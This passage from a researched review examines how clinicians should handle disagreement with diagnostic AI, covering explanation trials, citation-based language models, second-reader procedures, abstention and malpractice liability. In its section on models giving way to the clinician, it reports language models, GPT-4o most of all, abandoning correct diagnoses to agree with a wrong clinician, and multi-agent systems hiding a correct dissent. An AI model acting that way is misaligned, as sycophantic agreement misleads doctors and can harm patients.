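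Seven of the clinicians used the sliders. On the images they corrected, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making corrections helps people match their trust in a model to its reliability, since 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But clinicians probably used the sliders more when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

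Clinicians who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. Everyone saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether having them was better than having none.

Only 14 of the 93 corrections that clinicians made with the sliders changed the model's diagnosis. Corrections generally made the list of features more accurate, but not the diagnoses. The model evidently weighted the features differently than a dermatologist would. A doctor who removes a false feature and sees no change learns that this feature wasn't decisive, but she still has to work out which ones were.

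In a companion experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who corrected its features agreed with it *more* often than the others. Being able to correct a model may therefore make people rely on it more or less, depending on the task.

### Heat maps and wrong advice

In 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat-map explanations with deliberately biased models. They hoped explanations would help clinicians notice when a model's reasoning was wrong, Michigan Engineering reported. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

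Each participant read the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them, according to Healthcare Dive. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) reports that the biased models lowered accuracy and that explanations did not reduce the harm.

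A smaller trial with geneticists had a similar result. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to see a classifier's predictions with or without explanations. The geneticists tried to recognise genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of children's faces. The explanations were heat maps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong about a third of them.

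Each geneticist gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the prediction, so the researchers could count changes in both directions. The table shows the share of answers that changed from wrong to right, minus the share that changed from right to wrong:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Classifier wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

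Wrong predictions did about as much harm with explanations as without them. When the classifier was wrong, the geneticists' confidence in their own answers fell more if they had seen explanations, but with only 31 participants, this could easily be chance. If the effect is real, a less confident geneticist might order a test even after accepting the wrong diagnosis.

Heat maps also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the additional gain from heat maps was not significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* singles out this experiment as one of the more reliable studies. It classed only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

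### Language models that cite their sources

A language model can support its diagnosis with passages from textbooks and guidelines, which a doctor can read for herself. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system, CORA, and tested it on 46 physicians working in dermatology. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that a hospital can install on its own computers.

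Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

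Chanda and colleagues then looked at the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | Physician judged that a passage supported CORA | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. In 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one. The passage might have been about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question.

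By the same figures, the citations were a weak guide to whether CORA was right. Physicians saw support for 71% of its right answers (121 of 171) and 48% of its wrong ones (23 of 48), so seeing support multiplied the odds that CORA was right by only about 1.5. Physicians relied on CORA too much when a citation looked good. When they saw no support, they relied on it too little, mostly rejecting its answer even though it was right in 50 of those 75 cases.

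Physicians ended up right on 141 of these 219 questions. They would have been right on 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer, because CORA was much better than they were at these questions. But a dermatologist can't expect to do better by always deferring to a classifier that is no more accurate than she is.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed physicians' minds, because no group saw the answers without them. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have thought a passage supported the answer because they already found the answer plausible. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory evidence, which would show how much the citations matter.

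### Models that give way to the clinician

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may change its answer after the doctor shares hers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, some of which reasoned for longer before answering. The researchers simulated the clinicians by adding written opinions to the prompt.

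When the prompt included an expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. When it included reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often. The researchers had told the models to do their own analysis both times. Some of the gain probably came from the models repeating the correct diagnosis from the expert's list.

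Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with each model. When the model was wrong, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and when it was right, for a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often three of the configurations gave way:

| | Clinician right, model wrong | Clinician wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
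| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o nearly always changed its answer to match the clinician's view, so its agreement was almost no evidence that she was right. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to change its answer after a correct argument as after a wrong one, which made its agreement better evidence. But it also kept its original answer after most of the correct arguments. These models are no longer the newest, and a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

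A clinician who wants an independent opinion should therefore ask a language model for its diagnosis before revealing her own. If she has already argued the model into agreement, she may take its answer as confirmation when it mostly repeats her own. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking first, particularly with models that tend to agree. They also tried telling three models "I am not confident in my reasoning", which largely prevented misleading opinions from reducing the models' accuracy and preserved the benefit of expert opinions.

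### Why the evidence on wrong advice is still thin

In these experiments, good advice usually improved doctors' accuracy, and wrong advice led some of them to abandon correct answers. None showed that explanations made doctors significantly less likely to do so. Explanations significantly raised overall accuracy in the eye-tracking study, but not in the earlier melanoma study or the trials with neurosurgeons and geneticists.

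The results may conflict less than they seem to. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the first melanoma study, 0.8 among the neurosurgeons and 2.8 in the eye-tracking study. Explanations may have a small benefit that only some experiments are large enough to detect. Or they may only make doctors follow a mostly accurate classifier a little more often, which would not help the clinician in the opening case.

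Researchers need many cases of wrong advice to tell these possibilities apart, and an accurate classifier produces few. In the first melanoma study, each clinician probably saw about three. By a standard formula, a trial with two separate groups would need about 1,400 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 63% to 68%. At three decisions per clinician, each group would need around 470 clinicians.

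Researchers can make such a trial smaller by including more wrong advice, as Sümer's group did. But participants who see mistakes in a third of cases may become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where months of correct diagnoses could make them less careful.

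## Can the conflict be settled without an explanation?

Explanations have so far done little to help doctors reject wrong advice. Some philosophers think a doctor can do without them if someone has tested the classifier thoroughly. Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that medicine has long relied on treatments because they work, even when nobody can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods.

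Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

Defenders of explanations often cite a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept them alive. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care. Using it to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that task. This is a fair reply, but someone has to notice the odd pattern before thinking to test for it, and noticing it is easier with a model people can read.

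*Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines the comparison between classifiers and medicines. Both rest more on observed associations than on theory, and how they work is often obscure. If randomised trials can still show that a drug works, perhaps they can do the same for a classifier. Researchers have already run such trials. One randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read by two people or by one person with AI. Early results showed similar cancer detection in both groups and much less work for staff in the AI group.

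Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison with drugs proves less than it seems to. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs despite their opacity, but that experience doesn't automatically carry over to classifiers. For example, a classifier that learned to detect COVID-19 from fever and loss of smell may become less accurate as the virus mutates and the symptoms change. Its users can't predict this if they don't know which symptoms it relies on. Ratti and Zuchowski would therefore use the comparison as a guide to designing tests for AI.

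### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports the case for testing with reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. For example, people with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a cup on the table without knowing how vision works. Durán and Jongsma apply this view to medical AI and call it computational reliabilism. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable and gives the right result most of the time.

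Staff can't observe reliability directly, so Durán and Jongsma use four indicators of it:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with real data. For a skin classifier, the real data would be pathology results.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- **A history of use.** They look at where similar programs have succeeded and failed.
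- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

These indicators can give different results in different hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

They also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. The argument works well against heat maps and written reports, but it is weaker against simple experiments on the classifier, since anyone can wash off a pen mark, take another photograph and see whether the score falls.

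A clinician could test the classifier's robustness on her own patient by photographing the lesion several times, with and without a ruler in the frame and under different lamps. If melanoma scores 0.8 in some pictures and 0.3 in others, she has good reason to give the classifier less weight. If the score stays at 0.8, she has ruled out a passing shadow as the cause, but not a misleading feature that appears in every picture.

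### Two reliable sources that disagree

Reliabilism was meant to show when a doctor may trust one source, but the opening case has two. The clinician has trained for years and usually gets such cases right, so her belief in disease x comes from a reliable process. The classifier has passed its tests, so its answer, y, does too. Each result would be justified on its own, but they can't both be true, and she can't tell which to believe from knowing that each source is right about 80% of the time.

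A reliabilist can reply that the clinician should ask how often each source is right when the two disagree. The German melanoma study provides these figures for ADAE and dermatologists, and they are much more useful than two overall accuracy rates. But they are still averages, and the clinician may not know whether her patient resembles the patients in the study.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) concede in *Response to our reviewers* that the degree of trust depends on the indicators, and that it remains an open question how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions.

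Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) raise a different objection in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They discuss a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that even if the system is reliable and its prediction is true, the doctor doesn't *know* it is true, because the system might have malfunctioned, he can't check the output, and the stakes are high. From his perspective he could easily have been wrong, so he is lucky to be right, much like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

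The argument might also count against relying on blood tests, since a doctor can't check most of those results herself either, and a laboratory analyser can malfunction. Laboratories check for this by regularly running samples with known values, and hospitals could similarly test the AI on photographs of lesions that pathologists have already diagnosed. That would catch a broken camera or a faulty software update without explaining any diagnosis, though it wouldn't catch an error peculiar to one patient.

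Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about knowledge, the clinician still has to decide what to do. She doesn't know that the patient has y, but she probably doesn't know that he has x either once a reliable classifier has contradicted her. High stakes are as much a reason to be careful about ignoring the classifier as about following it.

### Asking a second person

She could also ask someone else. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, but it aims for accuracy, whereas Kempt and Nagel were mainly concerned with responsibility.

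Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, each doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent:

| First doctor | AI | Share of cases | What happens | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | Answer stands | 60% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% | Second doctor decides | 0.75 × 15% = 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% | Second doctor decides | 0.75 × 20% = 15% |
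| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% | Answer stands | 0% |

Adding up the last column gives an accuracy of 86.25%, better than any of the three alone. The second doctor is needed in 35% of cases. If *h* is the doctors' accuracy and *a* is the AI's, the general formula is:

accuracy = (h × a) + h × [h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a]

The first term is how often the doctor and the AI are both right. The bracketed part is how often they disagree, and the second doctor gets a share *h* of those cases right.

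Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Two of the datasets were about skin cancer and two about growths in the colon, while others covered fake videos, hotel reviews and criminal reoffending. They took answers that people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and worked out what the procedure would have produced, rather than running it in a clinic.

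The confirmation procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and 4.45 points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations. In one of these, based on the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations had not improved on the AI's diagnosis alone, but the confirmation procedure added 3 points. It did worse in three comparisons, all about spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on that task, which is close to guessing, so a second person's judgment could do little to settle a disagreement.

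The gain came from what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed:

| Share of disagreements that ended with the right answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person saw the AI's advice and decided | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decided without seeing the advice | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often when it was right, but also more often when it was wrong.

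The second person therefore helps most when the AI is usually right in disagreements. Across the 10 datasets, the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements. ADAE was right in only 48% of its disagreements with the German dermatologists. If the rates in the table applied there, a second dermatologist would get 58.5% of the disagreements right, only 0.5 points more than a dermatologist who saw ADAE's advice. Dermatologists may not behave like the people in these datasets, but the 4.45 points shouldn't be taken as a forecast for two equally good diagnosticians.

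### When they make the same mistakes

The 86.25% accuracy in the example depends on independent errors. Suppose the doctor and the AI are both wrong in 12% of cases instead of 5%, perhaps because some melanomas look harmless to both. Their individual accuracies are still 75% and 80%, so they must both be right in 67% of cases and disagree in 21%. If the second doctor gets 75% of those disagreements right, overall accuracy falls to about 83%. If the second doctor also shares the first doctor's mistakes and gets only 62% of the disagreements right, which is about the average in the 10 datasets, overall accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the AI alone.

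A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), examines many combinations of accuracy and shared error. When doctors and AI make nearly the same mistakes, the procedure never beats both the AI and a majority vote of three people. When people share mistakes with each other but not with the AI, the procedure can beat the three-person vote even if the AI is somewhat less accurate than they are. On six real datasets, it was up to 10 points more accurate than that vote and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments.

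The choice of second person matters too. In *Beyond AI advice*, weak performers did 17 points better with a strong performer as tie-breaker than with AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, people at every level did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital should therefore save its best diagnosticians for disagreements, which made up between 22% and 49% of cases in the 10 datasets. Danish breast screening used a similar arrangement before AI. According to the University of Helsinki's *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, two radiologists read each scan and a third joined them if they disagreed, and several regions have since added AI to this process.

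This is a reason for the clinician in the opening case to wake her superior, but only if he judges the lesion before hearing the other opinions, because the figures for a second person's judgment come from people who judged alone.

His answer may still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the accuracies are those in the example, x and y are equally common, and errors are independent. If he agrees with the clinician, the odds for x are 3 × 3 ÷ 4, or 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If he agrees with the AI, the probability of y is 80%. If y is melanoma, the procedure can therefore settle on x while the patient still has a 31% chance of having melanoma.

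### Models that decline to answer

Some disagreements would never arise if the classifier gave no diagnosis when it was likely to be wrong. Developers can set a minimum confidence level and have the classifier pass any case below it to a doctor. They then measure how many cases it diagnoses and how accurate those diagnoses are.

The overconfident classifier in the earlier calibration table diagnosed 1,000 lesions and got 69% right. If it answered only when its confidence was around 0.8 or 0.9, it would diagnose 700 and get 74% of them right. If it answered only at around 0.9, it would diagnose 400 and get 80% right. Doctors would then have to diagnose the other 600 without it, and those would probably include many of the hardest.

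A minimum confidence score doesn't protect against images unlike anything in the training data, because softmax can produce high scores for those too. Developers can add a check like the one in *CAMEO*, which compares new images with the training images, and have the program send unfamiliar ones to a dermatologist regardless of score.

Another method, conformal prediction, lets a program give several diagnoses instead of one. Suppose that in 90% of test cases, the correct diagnosis scored at least 0.10. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores 0.10 or more. With the earlier scores of 0.80 for melanoma, 0.13 for a nevus and 0.07 for a keratosis, it would list melanoma and nevus. About 90% of its lists will contain the correct diagnosis, as long as new patients resemble the test patients. A clinician who thinks the lesion is a nevus would see that the program hasn't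 ruled this out.

Following a suggestion by Grote, Durán and Jongsma accept a measure of the program's uncertainty as a further indicator of reliability, but they don't think it can justify trust by itself. The 2026 proof by Nalisnick and colleagues supports this caution, since it applies to any program that has to choose which cases to hand over to the doctor without knowing everything the doctor knows. The 10-dataset comparison by Berger and colleagues is little help in judging the value of letting a program decline to answer, because they counted "undefined" answers from the colonoscopy AI as errors. They did the same with a language model that was unsure about 65% of true news headlines.

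Some newer systems have several language models discuss a case and agree on an answer, which can hide disagreement that might have been a reason to call a doctor. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases handled by six such systems. In 98.42% of cases, the models repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence. In 5.11%, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. A doctor who sees only the agreed answer may not learn that one of the models was right, so these systems should also show her the dissenting views.

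The classifier in the opening case might not decline, since 0.8 is fairly high confidence. If the developers had set the minimum at 0.85, it would have passed the case to the clinician, and she would have acted on her own diagnosis. The disagreement would be gone, but only because she hadn't seen a score that was evidence against her diagnosis, so a program that declines should still show its scores.

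### Deciding what to do while the diagnosis is uncertain

A clinician can often act without settling the diagnosis. Suppose she thinks a lesion is an ordinary mole, the classifier returns melanoma, and she ends up estimating a 50% chance of melanoma. She has to choose between removing the lesion and leaving it.

Let *p* be the probability of melanoma. Removing a harmless mole does some harm, such as a scar and a risk of infection. Removing a melanoma does a great deal of good compared with leaving it, even after subtracting the harm of the operation. On average, then:

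net benefit of removal = (p × benefit) − ((1 − p) × harm)

Removal is the better choice when this is above zero, which means that *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × harm. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which she should operate:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If removing a melanoma does 49 times as much good as removing a harmless mole does harm, the threshold for removal is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A 50% probability of melanoma is far above that, so she should remove the lesion. If the benefit were only four times the harm, the threshold would be 20%, and she should still remove it.

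The same calculation shows how little an explanation might matter here. Suppose she learned that the classifier had responded entirely to ink, so its answer was worthless. She would go back to her own opinion, which gave a 80% chance of a mole and a 20% chance of melanoma, still ten times the 2% threshold. If she learned instead that the classifier had used all the information she had and more, the probability of melanoma would be 80%. She would remove the lesion in either case, so she can book the operation without finding out which is true.

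Doctors already act on low probabilities. In the German study, surgeons removed 575 lesions that the dermatologist and ADAE had both classed as something other than melanoma. Thirty were melanomas, which means about 18 unnecessary excisions for every melanoma caught. Anyone who thinks that was worthwhile must value catching a melanoma at least 18 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary excision, which puts their threshold for excision at a melanoma probability of about 5% or lower.

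The threshold varies between patients. It is higher for a lesion on the eyelid, where surgery can do more damage, or for a very frail patient who is unlikely to live long enough to benefit. It also depends on what the patient cares about. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient called Hannah, for whom a certain treatment would be very bad because it would stop her doing something important to her. Two patients with the same probability of disease can have good reasons to choose differently, so no classifier can determine the right choice from the probability alone.

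Removing the lesion also lets a pathologist examine it, which usually settles whether it was melanoma, although pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline cases. Similarly, when the conflict is between eczema and ringworm, the doctor can scrape off a few flakes of skin and look for fungus under a microscope before prescribing a steroid cream. The test can miss a fungus, but it is quick and cheap, and if it is clearly positive, she knows which treatment to use. When a test like this exists, doing it is usually a better use of ten minutes than trying to work out why the classifier gave its diagnosis.

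### When no test can settle it in time

The problem returns when the right treatment depends on who is correct and no good test is available. If an unnecessary treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold for treating is 50%. With a threshold of 2%, it didn't matter whether the chance of disease was 20% or 80%, but with a threshold of 50%, the clinician would treat the patient only at 80%.

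Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, and the doctor's estimate is 5% while the algorithm's is 30%. Waiting for more evidence then means following the doctor's estimate until the baby gets worse, so it is not a neutral compromise.

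In the breast cancer case that Schmidt and colleagues discuss, the question is whether cancer will return within five years. A biopsy can show whether a piece of tissue contains cancer today, but it can't answer that question. If the doctor estimates the risk at 20%, the system estimates it at 50%, and chemotherapy is worthwhile above 30%, the doctor has to decide on treatment before anyone can know which estimate was right.

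Even afterwards, it may be unclear whether the clinician or the system was right. If the patient has chemotherapy and the cancer never returns, the treatment may have worked or she may never have needed it. The same is true of a baby who gets antibiotics and stays well. So a hospital can't learn from these disagreements by counting who turned out to be right, as it can with moles that a pathologist has examined. It would need to compare treated patients with similar patients who weren't treated, and doctors may be unwilling to withhold treatment from patients whom either they or the system consider at high risk.

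## Who must justify the decision, and to whom?

A clinician may have to defend her choice even when nobody can establish whether she or the classifier was right. A patient who is harmed can sue her, and perhaps the hospital or the manufacturer, but not the classifier.

Pozzi and colleagues see this unequal responsibility as a problem for the view that doctors should defer to AI. To be answerable to a patient, a doctor must be able to reconstruct the reasons for what she did. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on whether this requires an explanation from the AI. Some authors say it does, because doctors are responsible for the evidence they use. Others reply that accuracy is enough for responsible use. But if the clinician and the classifier are equally accurate, accuracy justifies following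 either one equally well.

In 2018, Japan's health ministry described AI as strictly a tool and left final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026). The article questions whether "tool" still fits software that now has much more influence on doctors' decisions. In its hypothetical example, a physician suspects an abnormality on a scan but drops the finding because the AI reports none, which harms the patient. Under the ministry's rule, she is responsible for that diagnosis even though she changed it to match the AI's.

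Ordinary people sometimes blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. After learning that the law doesn't allow this, they moved the AI's share to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed it, depending on how the researchers counted. In a hospital the user would be the doctor, though none of the cases in the study were clinical.

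### Defensive medicine

The two researchers who devised the opening case worry that opaque AI will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors try to protect themselves from blame. A mistake made by following a program with a good record is easier to defend than one made by overruling it. The clinician may also start to interpret what she sees on the skin to fit the classifier's answer.

Mansi and Riedl (2025) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that doctors already practise defensively by ordering extra tests or referring difficult patients elsewhere. They cite research that found doctors often misjudge their legal risk, and that policy changes do little to change how they perceive it. A doctor who thinks she'll be liable for ignoring AI may hesitate to use her own judgment, while one who thinks she'll be liable whatever she does may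 ignore the AI altogether.

Mansi and Riedl interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary program that recommends drug doses. The physicians still thought their own clinical judgment was the best protection for patients and themselves. But they worried that they or their colleagues would default to the program's answer in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how to change their medical notes.

With a suspicious mole, the defensive choice is usually to operate if either the doctor or the classifier suspects melanoma. In the German study, that policy would have missed the fewest melanomas, so many doctors would choose it even if they had no fear of being sued. Defensive medicine is more worrying when the two diagnoses need incompatible treatments and the choice that is easier to defend is less likely to be right.

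### What mock jurors decided

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

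Information about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist's case. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

These figures suggest how the law could pull a doctor away from the more likely diagnosis. Suppose either mistake would do equal harm and lead to a lawsuit. She loses 75% of the time if she wrongly overruled the classifier and 50% of the time if she wrongly followed it. If *q* is the probability that the classifier is right:

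chance of losing a lawsuit if she overrules it = q × 0.75

chance of losing a lawsuit if she follows it = (1 − q) × 0.50

Following the classifier is legally safer whenever *q* is above 0.40. At 0.45, her own diagnosis is more likely to be right, but she has a 34% chance of losing a lawsuit if she keeps it and a 28% chance if she follows the classifier. However, the 50% figure comes from a case in which the radiologist and the AI agreed. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis, like the physician in the Japanese example.

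Two other experiments asked about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read about a physician whose patient had ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

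Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury. The table shows the average ratings (the article prints one of them as 60.07, evidently meaning 6.07):

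| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to use the standard dose, but that physician had both overruled the AI and given a nonstandard dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of overruling the AI. In 2020, Americans rated a physician 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was. In 2023, the difference was only 0.42 points. German physicians' ratings differed by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 for the standard one,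 and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily stop doctors from following AI. Their results also partly support the worry about defensive medicine, since a doctor seems somewhat safer when the AI agrees with her. In the opening case, both diseases presumably have a standard treatment, so medical custom doesn't favour either diagnosis.

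A doctor may be able to reduce the legal risk of overruling AI by examining the scan before she sees the AI's finding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment by Bernstein's group, with 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the warning.

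The clinician could likewise write down her diagnosis before looking at the classifier's result, and then examine the lesion again. This would also make it harder for her to work backwards from the classifier's answer, a risk Kempt and Nagel feared. But her notes would show if she had abandoned a correct diagnosis, and none of these experiments tested how jurors would react to that.

The studies also used short written cases in which the patient had already come to harm. In a real trial, expert witnesses could explain how often the AI is wrong, and the first Bernstein experiment suggests this would matter.

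### What the patient can be told

The clinician also has to explain the decision to the patient before treatment. In the UK, the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* requires doctors to take reasonable care that patients know about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. Many American states have a similar rule, while others require doctors to disclose what doctors customarily would.

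A patient deciding whether to have a mole removed would want to know that it had a 40% chance of being melanoma. The clinician can tell him this without knowing why the classifier reported melanoma. She can explain why she thinks the mole is harmless, and say that a classifier with a record similar to hers reported melanoma using only a photograph. She can describe the scar that removal would leave and the danger of waiting. She should also tell him that nobody knows what in the photograph led to the classifier's result.

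The patient still can't judge whether the program's reasons apply to him. This matters more if he is choosing between chemotherapy and no treatment than if he is having a mole removed. The researchers behind the opening case worry that patients can't properly consent when they don't know the basis for a prediction or how confident to be in it.

*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that an informed choice must rest on evidence-based medicine, and that without explainability nobody can check whether a decision followed from a correct reading of the guidelines and research. This is a stronger objection to a program that recommends treatment than to one that classifies photographs. A skin classifier doesn't interpret guidelines, and if it gives a mole a 40% chance of being melanoma, another doctor can still check whether removing the mole is consistent with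 them.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need not offer a treatment they don't consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports them. That ruling might allow a clinician not to mention a classifier's absurd result to the patient. But it would be a poor justification for hiding her disagreement with a classifier that is right as often as she is, because the patient might have asked for a second opinion.

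A clinician's account of how the program influenced her may be wrong. *Healthcare AI* cites an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, and adding explanations did not increase the effect. Doctors' reports of how much the explanations had influenced them were unrelated to the actual influence. If the clinician wrote down her diagnosis before seeing the program's, she could give the patient a more reliable account.

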